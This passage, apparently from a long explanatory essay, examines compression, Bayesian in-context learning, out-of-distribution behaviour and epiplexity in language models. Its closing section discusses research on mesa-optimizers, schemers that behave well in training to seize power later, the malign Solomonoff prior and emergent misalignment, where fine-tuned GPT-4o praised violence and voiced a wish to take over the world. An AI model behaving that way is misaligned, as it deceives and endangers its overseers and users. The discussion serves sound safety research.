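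The two groups disagree about very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brings the transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly back toward memorizing even with many tasks, at least with the urns. If so, the threshold depends partly on when training stops. They add that memorizing might never take over if the two predictors make nearly the same predictions. They also found that wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorized more.

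They don't accept the label "non-Bayesian" either, since ridge regression is exactly Bayesian if the prior covers every possible list of numbers. That seems right, but it makes the word "Bayesian" less informative. The explanation now depends mostly on the choice of prior, which the formula gets from two predictors that the researchers picked by hand. Nobody knows how to write down the corresponding predictors for web text, where Genewein and colleagues call even the definition of a "task" elusive.

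### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to make the family of tasks as wide as possible. They generated random programs in a programming language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict up to 256 symbols of output. With unlimited programs, computing time and network capacity, the best predictor for such data would be Solomonoff's.

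That ideal cannot be computed for comparison, so the researchers also trained networks on a narrower family of sequences, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. This family has an exact Bayesian predictor, and the largest transformer's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from that predictor's. On the random programs, larger networks had lower losses, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict.

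The networks trained on random programs transferred only modestly to other problems. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that random programs seldom resemble the tasks people care about, whereas language models train on text that people wrote. A universal family can therefore be a poor choice in practice.

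The transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, even for the family where they had matched the exact predictor. The exact predictor works at any length, so the transformers had learned to produce its forecasts under training conditions without learning an equally general procedure.

### When the order of examples matters

If the examples in a prompt are independent, a Bayesian predictor that treats them as independent gives the same forecast whatever their order. The forecasts of real language models often change with the order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models for a related requirement, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to generate the other 50. The generated results give the model no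 new information about the drug, so its forecast should stay the same on average as it reads them.

Falck and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial problems. The property held over short runs of invented data, but over longer runs the forecasts drifted. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule predicts. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

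Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behavior only at the minimum of the training loss, so the violations show how far real models are from that minimum. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) then measured that distance in bits in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They proved that a model's average extra code length relative to a Bayesian predictor is the sum of two parts, the error that remains after averaging the model's forecasts over all orderings and the extra length from using a single ordering.

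They then gave two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, 256 random zeros and ones and asked them to predict the next one. After 1 percent of uniform guessing was mixed into the forecasts, the smaller model used 0.020 bits more than the Bayesian predictor and the larger used 0.011 more. These gaps are small, but by then the Bayesian predictor itself is only about 0.003 bits per symbol worse than one that knows the true probabilities. The gap was larger on harder problems. After 100 pairs of numbers related by a noisy linear rule, the 7-billion-weight model used 0.13 extra bits on the next digit. With two input numbers instead of one, it used 0.32 extra bits.

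Small transformers trained on a single family of tasks can come closer to the ideal predictor. In a regression test in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap essentially vanished after three or four examples.

Falck and colleagues are right that these language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors, and Chlon and colleagues accept this. Researchers can still claim that the models approximate Bayesian prediction, but the claim is less informative the larger the measured gap between the models' predictions and the exact Bayesian ones. Researchers can't compute the exact Bayesian forecast for large models reading ordinary text, so, as Genewein and colleagues explain, they have to rely on indirect evidence such as compression rates.

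### Which family did the model learn?

Elmoznino and colleagues also tried their Mastermind task on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The hidden code had eight digits from 1 to 6, and each example gave a guess, the number of digits in the right place, and the number of correct digits in the wrong place. Although GPT-4 also received a description of the task, its predictions were far worse than those of a small transformer trained on Mastermind, and worse than a baseline that ignored the guesses and used only the frequencies of earlier answers. GPT-4 is too old for this result to indicate what current models can do, but it shows that a model can have a low average loss on varied text and still need many bits to encode the data from a particular task.

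In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how large this effect can be. Suppose a task appears in one training document out of 1,000, and a model's average loss is 0.1 bits per document above that of the ideal mixture. The ideal mixture would need at most about 10 extra bits to identify the task. The actual model could guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions in every such document, wasting up to 100 bits each time, and its average loss would rise by only 0.1 bits. Li and Teng proved that the worst-case extra error is proportional to the gap in average loss divided by the task's share of the training data. The extra loss averaged over all tasks, weighted by their shares of the training data, is still 0.1 bits, so a model can do well on a broad benchmark and badly on a rare task.

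By the same formula, developers could cut the possible waste from about 100 bits to about 1 by raising the task's share from one document in 1,000 to one in ten, if the overall gap stayed at 0.1 bits. For a task with no share, even the ideal mixture has no guarantee, and Genewein and colleagues note that no prompt could make it settle on that task. Large text models can adapt further than this might suggest, as Chinchilla did when it compressed images and sound, but the theory doesn't predict how far.

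So compression explains why a model that has learned a family of tasks will work out from a few examples which of them it faces, but it doesn't determine which family the model learns. As Sterkenburg emphasizes, no learning method is universal, "Bayesian or otherwise", and a mixture needs a source for its weights. For a language model, they come from the training text, the length of training, and the network's size and architecture. Raventós and colleagues trained all their transformers to minimize the same kind of loss on the same kind of problem, but those trained on 64 tasks could solve only those 64, while those trained on 32,768 could also solve new ones.

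## Behavior on inputs unlike the training data

People send language models many prompts that were rare or absent in the training text, such as questions about invented words or instructions written to confuse the model. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if the process behind the training data would produce it rarely or never. The guarantees for new text from the same source don't cover such inputs. A low loss limits how a model can behave, and the limits are easy to calculate, but they are weakest for these inputs. Compressing text almost perfectly therefore doesn't show that the model has found the process that produced it.

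### What a low loss limits

Suppose a model's expected code length per document is within $d$ bits of the best possible, which is the entropy of the source. Let $P(A)$ be the share of real documents that have some property $A$, such as containing an insult. Let $Q(A)$ be the share among documents that the model writes from scratch, with no prompt. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

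$$|Q(A)-P(A)|\le\sqrt{\frac{d\ln 2}{2}}.$$

With $d=0.01$, the two shares differ by at most about 6 percentage points. So if 2 percent of real documents contain an insult, at most about 8 percent of the model's documents will.

But $d$ counts bits over a whole document. A model that is 0.01 bits per token worse than the best possible has $d=10$ on documents of 1,000 tokens, and the formula then gives a bound of 1.86. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out.

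A sharper inequality would not help much. A model could predict perfectly except at the first token, where it gives a probability of 1023/1024 to a nonsense word that begins no real document and divides the remaining 1/1024 among the real first words in the right proportions. It would use 10 more bits than the best possible model on the first token of every real document and no extra bits afterwards, which averages to 0.01 bits per token over a 1,000-token document. Yet nearly every document it writes would begin with the nonsense word, and what follows could be anything.

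Most people give a language model a prompt and read what comes next. Let $p$ be the share of real documents that begin with a certain prompt, and let $e$ be the average number of bits the model wastes on the text after it. These documents add $p\cdot e$ bits to the model's expected excess per document. The average excess on all other documents is zero or more, apart from a correction for how often the model expects the prompt itself, and that part of the excess is never negative either. Nothing can therefore offset the $p\cdot e$ bits, and

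$$e\le\frac{d}{p}.$$

Li and Teng's result on rare tasks divides by a share in the same way. The table shows the limits when $d$ is only 0.01. The last column comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to the text after the prompt.

| Share of documents with the prompt | Most bits wasted after it | Largest error in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.59 |
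| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | no useful limit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | no useful limit |

Any particular long prompt is far rarer than one in a million. If a prompt has 50 tokens and the best possible predictor needs 3 bits per token, its probability is about $2^{-150}$. The bound is more useful for whole classes of prompts. If one document in ten opens with a request for a recipe, the average waste after such requests is at most $10d$ bits, although a few unusual requests may account for all of it. A prompt that never occurs has $p=0$, so there is no limit, and the model can continue it in any way without changing its loss.

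### Equal loss, different behavior

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* with a very simple language. They trained small transformers on strings such as "aabb", which are defined by two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A model could still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

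The trained transformers kept the first rule for 43.7 percent of the impossible prompts, averaged over 20 training runs, while untrained ones never did. The trained models therefore generalized to these prompts to some extent, although the loss did not reward them for it. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra loss term, based on helpful completions of such prompts for one model and misleading completions for the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the ordinary model, but they differed widely in how often they kept the first rule. The 43.7 percent must therefore come from the inductive biases of the network and its training, meaning the kinds of solution they tend toward when more than one fits the data.

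The same thing can happen with prompts that are merely rare. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that fits its pretraining data perfectly will learn from examples in its prompt. Reizinger and colleagues start from such a model and swap its two most likely answers after certain long lists of examples. Longer lists are less probable, so they can make the effect on the loss as small as they like by using long enough lists. The altered model still gives the wrong answer after those lists. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a model that fits its data almost perfectly will learn from examples in its prompt.

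Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to fine-tuning. This difference matters for emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful.

Nobody trains language models on misleading completions of impossible strings, so these results don't imply that ordinary models behave wildly on unfamiliar inputs. They do show that one can't infer good behavior from the loss alone. Proponents of the compression view could add a preference for short descriptions, which may break the tie between models of equal loss, but their conclusion would then depend on that preference and on how they measure length. For example, a program that adds b's until the numbers of a's and b's match would complete "abaa" correctly, while one that counts only the a's before the first b would not. Neither program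 seems likely to be much shorter than the other.

The Solomonoff predictor has the same difficulty. Its regret bound limits the total extra loss on whatever sequence occurs. Suppose two predictors in the mixture have given identical probabilities to everything so far but differ on what follows a word that has not yet appeared. Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, even after a trillion tokens. When the word appears, the mixture's forecast depends on the initial weights, which depend on the choice of programming language.

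The bound allows up to 8,000 bits of extra loss relative to a correct predictor with an 8,000-bit program, and all of it could fall on the first unfamiliar passage. The mixture would learn from these errors, but too late for someone who acts on the first answer. Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of the Solomonoff predictor, there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

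### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Experiments have to settle whether ordinary training finds the right regularities. Planetary motion makes a good test because two very different descriptions fit it. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

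In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets in a different solar system at regular time intervals. The transformer predicted positions in solar systems absent from its training data with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

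The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces, using the true force at 1 percent of the points on our solar system's orbits. A model that already represented masses and distances should need few examples. The fine-tuned model predicted the forces at the other points poorly, while a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples.

In a larger version of the test, with thousands of solar systems, Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that would reproduce the transformer's predicted forces. Searches on five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance. With the simple method, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

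They found something similar after training several kinds of network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A network's top choice was a legal move about nine times in ten or more. But when they fine-tuned the networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense because predicting the next move in a legal game requires knowing which moves are available, but not necessarily the color of every tile. The results were better for a simple task about moving along a line, at least when the line had only a few positions. Networks that did better on the Othello tests also learned other tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which player had more tiles.

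In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to tokenization. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the tokens for neighboring positions started with unrelated representations. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the learned token representations had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. The network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it can't recover distances accurately.

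Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. What these transformers learned depended on how many earlier positions they could see:

| Positions visible | $R^2$ for reading out the ellipse | $R^2$ for reading out the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
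| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Two positions are enough in principle, because Newton's law determines the next position from the current one and the one before. A transformer that saw 100 positions could fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. It made smaller errors, because fitting many points averages out the noise. Anyone choosing between the two models by prediction error would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses.

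The most useful result of the orbit experiments for the compression view is that the transformer with the longer context found a good description of the orbits, but not the one needed for other problems in physics. It described each orbit as an ellipse, which is short and accurate. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based transformer would perform better in situations far outside its training data. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from internal activity during ordinary orbits, so it doesn't establish that either transformer would pass Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

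Language models succeed on some inputs that look nothing like their training text. Chinchilla, for example, compressed images and speech, although small transformers trained on Wikipedia made them larger. The models differed in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the result.

Language models often struggle when familiar concepts appear in new contexts. In *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, Wold, Charpentier and Simon found that models generalized better when the component parts in the training data had higher entropy, meaning that the data were spread more evenly over the possible parts. Entropy can't be the whole explanation, though, because random noise has the highest entropy and a model can learn nothing from it.

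### Separating structure from noise

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January 2026, proposes a measure of the part of the data from which a model can learn. It starts from the two-part code and adds a time limit. Let $X$ be a whole dataset, and let $\mathcal P_T$ be the set of programs that can assign probabilities to such datasets within time $T$. The best program is

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big[\,|P|+\mathbb E\big(-\log_2 P(X)\big)\Big],$$

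where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected code length of the data. The epiplexity of $X$ is $|P^*|$, the length of the best program. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to an observer with that much computing power.

Fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can assign every outcome the same probability. A string that repeats 01 has little epiplexity or entropy. The coin that lands heads nine times in ten also has little epiplexity, since the program only needs one number, the probability of heads. The 469 bits needed for 1,000 flips are almost all entropy.

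The time limit makes the biggest difference for pseudorandom generators. With unlimited time, a program could try every seed and find that a million bits of output contain only a few hundred bits of information. For a program with a realistic time limit, the output of a secure generator has nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, as coin flips would.

The theory behind epiplexity is still limited. The paper's only proven result about large amounts of epiplexity is that, if one-way functions exist, some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity estimated for real data.

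### Three paradoxes about information

The paper motivates its definition with three statements that seem to follow from ordinary information theory but conflict with experience.

Applying a fixed function to data never increases the data's Shannon entropy, and it increases their Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the function's program. These results seem to imply that a fixed procedure cannot create information. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and it needed megabytes of weights to store what it had learned. What it learned is new information only to an observer with limited computing power, because an observer with unlimited computing power could derive all of it from the rules.

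The paper tests this with cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern is periodic, and the models quickly learned to predict it. Under rule 30 the row looks random, and the loss never fell. Under rule 54 moving patterns form and interact, and the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of them. The three rules are about equally long and take about the same time to run, but only rule 54 produced much epiplexity.

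The second statement is that the order of data doesn't matter, so $X$ followed by $Y$ contains the same amount of information as $Y$ followed by $X$. But language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left, and a one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. In one experiment, a transformer had to predict the result of eight steps of the rule 30 cellular automaton from the starting row, or the starting row from the result. It reached the lowest possible loss in the forward direction but not in reverse, though the two would be equally easy with unlimited computing.

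No model can have a lower expected loss than the process that generated its data, but Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery suggests that training can still teach a model something that process didn't contain. The writer can pick the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues.

In a numerical version of this, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model was given only part of the table. The program only looked up each probability. The model learned to look up the visible probabilities and to estimate the hidden ones from the preceding symbols. The model's estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

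Limited computing can also make the learned description longer than the true one. Models with little computing power predicted rule 54 best by learning more and more of its moving patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computing, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself. A model that applies the rule should work on any starting row, whereas one that knows a collection of patterns may fail on a row that produces different ones. So a learner can follow the minimum description length principle within its computing limits and still miss the description that would generalize furthest.

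### What the loss curve adds

Nobody can search through all programs, so epiplexity has to be estimated in practice. The simplest estimate is the area between a model's loss curve and its final level, which is also an estimate of the model's description length under a prequential code. In the earlier example of four batches, where the loss was 10, 6, 4 and 4 bits per token, this area was 8,000 bits. If the loss had been 4.5, 4, 4 and 4, it would have ended at the same level, but the area would have been only 500 bits. The area estimates how much the model had to learn to reach its final loss, which measures the randomness left over.

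For real data, the loss after $n$ tokens often follows a curve of the form $E+(n/D_0)^{-\beta}$, where $E$, $D_0$ and $\beta$ are constants. If the model is large enough for its size not to matter, the area over $D$ tokens is

$$\int_0^D\Big(\frac{n}{D_0}\Big)^{-\beta}dn-D\Big(\frac{D}{D_0}\Big)^{-\beta}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1/2$, this matches the square-root growth that Finzi and colleagues had found earlier in trained models.

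The area also grows if a badly tuned model learns slowly, even though the data contain no more structure. The paper therefore tunes the training settings and checks the results with requential coding, which gives a valid code for the model but takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The estimates from the area were typically several times larger than those from requential coding, but the two methods ranked the datasets similarly.

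By these estimates, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, which had more than small images. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was random detail. The paper suggests that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why pretraining on text transfers to so many other tasks. That may be right, but text also directly describes many of those tasks, and epiplexity doesn't measure that.

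### A worse loss and better transfer

The most direct evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from an experiment in which researchers wrote out the same online chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final board, and the second reversed that order. An ideal predictor would have the same total loss on both, but the first format is easier for a real transformer because the moves determine the board. In the second, the transformer has to work out which moves could have produced that board. With enough compute, transformers trained on the second format had a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity.

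The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of transformer on two new tasks. The two kinds were about equally accurate at choosing the best move in chess puzzles. The transformers that were given the board first were clearly more accurate, despite their worse pretraining loss, at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* attributes this to a richer understanding of the board. A simpler possible explanation is that the judging task starts from a written description of a board, and only the board-first transformers had trained on reading such descriptions before predicting something else, while the others had trained only on writing them. The experiment shows that a lower loss on the same games need not mean better transfer, but it is weaker evidence that epiplexity explains the difference.

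The paper warns that epiplexity is "not a guarantee of OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization to specific tasks". Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, regardless of what the structure is about, so a model could absorb a great deal from chess games and be no better at translating French.

### Choosing training data by epiplexity

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) used the measure to choose training data in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They suggest that one may want data that make the model as incompressible as possible, in the hope that some of what it learns will be useful elsewhere. This is compatible with wanting the most compressible model that fits a given dataset, but it is very different from the idea that shorter descriptions always generalize better.

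They first trained a separate 124-million-weight model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a text collection. Estimated epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tasks that the models had not trained for. But with only five points, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99.

Using epiplexity during training is harder because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, neither way of estimating it naturally gives a per-batch signal that takes little compute to obtain. Su and colleagues' method, EpiSelect, instead fits a curve to the loss on each source of text, predicts which source would add the most epiplexity next, and samples more from it. They compared it with sampling in proportion to each source's size and with ADO, an earlier method that also uses loss curves. The table gives average percent accuracy on ten tasks after training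 on a collection of 30 sources.

| Weights | By size | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

EpiSelect did better than sampling by size, but its advantage over ADO was negligible for the smaller model and half a percentage point for the larger. Su and colleagues also found that on the Pile, training on only its largest source, ordinary web pages, beat ADO, so they switched to another collection. This result suggests that comparisons of such methods depend heavily on which sources are available.

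Su and colleagues also trained one language model to write training text for another, rewarding it for text that raised the second model's estimated epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the second model's average score on seven language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7, but its perplexity on web text worsened from 24.7 to 27.4, so transfer again improved while the loss got worse. However, text from a model with no such reward raised the score to 76.0, and text from models with other rewards raised it to 75.9 and 76.3. Much of the improvement came from a single grammar test on which the original model's results varied widely between runs. Su and colleagues treat these gains as preliminary, and they have not shown that increasing their estimate of epiplexity increases epiplexity itself.

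## Whether simplicity favors harmful or hidden goals

When several models fit the training data equally well, a preference for short descriptions could determine which one training produces. Some AI safety researchers argue that a short program for capable behavior may be one that pursues a goal, and that the shortest suitable goal may not be the one the developers intended. Such a model could behave well throughout training, so the developers could not detect the problem from its loss.

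### Search as a short way to write a policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. If training produces a network that runs such a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer.

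Their example is a program that must output a path through a long maze. Suppose the maze has 10,000 junctions with two possible turns at each. A program that stores the path needs 10,000 bits for the list of turns. A program that tries routes until one reaches the exit might need 2,000 bits, however long the maze is. If training favors short programs, it may produce the one that searches, even if the training uses only one maze. That program would also solve other mazes.

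Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search becomes more useful as situations become more varied. Let $P$ be the total effort that training can put into shaping a network, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behavior. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of searching by itself uses up $f(x)$ bits of training effort, and the rest is spread over the $N$ situations. The effort that goes into each situation is then

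$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

If each bit of search ability takes 100 bits of training effort, this equals $P/N+x(1-100/N)$, so search is worth having when there are more than 100 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that the situations have nothing in common, because in practice one rule of thumb often works for many of them.

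A short program can also be slow. The stored path is long but takes almost no time to read out, while the search procedure may have to try thousands of dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on description length to favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavor them. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, which limits how much it can search before producing the next token. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes this limit, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that being able to save intermediate results makes learned search more likely.

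The maze example shows that search can be the shorter description, but not that training will find it. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, works by small improvements. It is therefore likely to find a search procedure only if unfinished versions of that procedure already help, and they may not. One of the grokking networks failed to learn even a short formula.

### How many bits a goal costs

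If training does produce a network that searches, the network could pursue a goal other than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. If the doors in later mazes are blue, an agent that learned to reach something red will skillfully navigate to other red objects.

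They argue that many more objectives match the intended one during training than match it everywhere, so some of the unintended ones are probably simpler. Biological evolution provides an analogy. Wanting food and avoiding pain are easy to specify in terms of an animal's senses. Early humans would have needed an innate model of DNA to care directly about spreading their genes, and that would have taken a much longer description.

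*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later for some other goal. They are more worrying than a misaligned agent that hides nothing, such as one that runs toward red objects. Almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, could give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that behaves well because it wants what its developers want needs one particular goal, which may take longer to describe. Carlsmith estimates about a 25 percent chance that ordinary training would turn sufficiently advanced goal-directed models into schemers, based only partly on arguments about simplicity.

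One objection is that specifying a goal takes very few bits. A model able to scheme must already have concepts of paperclips, money and human wishes, so making one of them its goal only requires a pointer to it. Picking one concept out of a billion takes 30 bits, while storing a network's trillion 16-bit weights takes 16 trillion. Carlsmith considers this point and doubts that differences in simplicity between goals matter much.

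Comparing the advantage with the network's total size is a little misleading, though. In the Solomonoff predictor, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 30-bit advantage means odds of about a billion to one. Nobody has shown that training is anywhere near that sensitive to simplicity, and the experiments on networks with random weights found only a rough bias toward simple functions. Tiny differences in performance could also outweigh the advantage, since 30 bits spread over ten trillion training tokens is three trillionths of a bit per token. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to use some of its computation to think about its training and check whether it is time to act. This could easily reduce its performance by more than that.

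The argument also treats a goal as a separate part that training could swap without changing the rest of the network. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for a fortune to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to improve the stacking. The altruist might well end up loving bricks and no longer caring about the original cause, because skills, habits and values are hard to separate. If networks are similar, "the length of the goal" may not have a clear meaning.

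Even if the goal is separate, it may not be stable. Once a model plays along in training for the sake of a later goal, its performance no longer depends on whether that goal is paperclips or staples. The goal could then drift, an observation Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, and a preference for short descriptions might push the model toward ever simpler goals. But a model that foresaw this would have less reason to play along, since its successor would want something else. Carlsmith tentatively guesses that a model that wanted paperclips but expected to end up wanting staples wouldn't play along.

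### Counting schemers

Another argument is based on the number of possible goals. In the general form given in *counting arguments in ai safety*, we should expect an X rather than a Y if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and we have no strong reason to expect a Y. A schemer could have any of a huge variety of goals, while a well-behaved model needs a suitable one, so schemers appear to outnumber well-behaved models.

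Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. The small network with seven inputs from the earlier experiments on simplicity illustrates this. If it trains on half of its 128 possible inputs, $2^{64}$ different functions fit the training cases perfectly, and on average they get half of the unseen cases wrong. Only one of them is right on every input. Yet such networks do far better than chance when the target is simple, because training doesn't pick among the functions at random.

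Defenders of the argument can answer that one should count programs, giving short ones more weight, instead of counting behaviors. Overfitting is then unlikely, because memorizing takes many bits. This is a reasonable correction, but it also limits how much the number of goals can matter. Suppose the schemers share a program of $A$ bits and differ only in their goals. A schemer whose goal takes $g$ bits has weight $2^{-(A+g)}$. As in the Occam bound, the numbers $2^{-g}$ add up to at most one, so all the schemers together weigh at most $2^{-A}$, however many goals there are. If a model with the intended goal needs $B$ bits plus $g_0$ bits for that goal, then

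$$\frac{\text{weight of all schemers}}{\text{weight of the intended model}}\le 2^{\,g_0-(A-B)}.$$

So the variety of goals can at most offset the bits needed to specify the intended one. Nobody knows how many bits that takes in a real network, or how many more the machinery for scheming would need. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and scheming needs more than 30 bits of extra machinery, the intended model has more weight. If scheming needs no extra machinery, because any good planner can work out that acting as if it had the intended goal is useful, the scheming models together could have up to about a billion times more weight.

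Some critics of Belrose and Pope add that overfitting is a poor comparison because engineers spent decades finding methods that avoid it. That is fair, but it only shows that good generalization in the past doesn't rule out scheming in the future, not that schemers are likely because there are many possible schemers. Carlsmith mostly relies on a looser version of that claim, in which many goals would lead to scheming and we understand training too poorly to dismiss the possibility. This seems to be a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't give us much of a way to calculate its probability.

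### Agents inside the Solomonoff predictor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that even an ideal preference for short programs could be dangerous. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The Solomonoff predictor includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few rules, is an example.
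2. Some of these universes run long enough to produce intelligent agents, who gradually gain control over much of their world.
3. To make predictions, the program must also read its output from somewhere, such as one cell of the grid at regular intervals. The agents could work out where such a program would probably look.
4. If the agents want to influence a world in which people rely on the Solomonoff predictor, they can put accurate predictions there for a long time and then a false one when an important decision depends on it.

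The agents' program competes with the honest one, which describes our universe and the position of the camera or other instrument that produces the data. Describing that position may take many bits. The agents' program might be shorter because the agents can use whichever output location is easiest to describe and can concentrate on data that somebody will use for important decisions.

Critics doubt that the agents could guess the output location well enough, because trying hard doesn't help if they know nothing about it. Defenders reply that the agents could control many likely locations at once and ignore those that would never produce interesting data. It is hard to see how anyone could settle this, because the answer depends on the programming language and on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down.

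The regret bound limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the agents' program is 30 bits shorter than the honest one and has predicted equally well so far. Each time it gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand, it loses about 10 bits relative to an honest program that was nearly certain. Three such false predictions would use up its advantage, but one at the right moment could be enough for the agents' purposes.

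This argument has little direct bearing on language models. Simulating a universe until it produces intelligent life takes far more computation than any network performs, so a realistic time limit excludes programs that do this. The argument mainly undermines the idea that an ideal compressor would be safe just because it is ideal.

### Narrow training that causes broad harm

Fine-tuning experiments offer more practical evidence about which solutions training favors. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for violence and a stated wish to take over the world. They named this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code didn't make it broadly harmful, and neither did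 fine-tuning it on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class.

How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, 20 percent, comes from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found higher rates after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found low but measurable rates after fine-tuning on preferences that were odd but not malicious.

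| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (GPT-4o) | 8, chosen afterwards | 20% |
| Insecure code (GPT-4o) | 48, fixed in advance | 6% |
| Medical | 168 | 26.8% |
| Financial | 168 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 168 | 27.3% |
| Odd aesthetic preferences | 8 | 5.9% of coherent answers |
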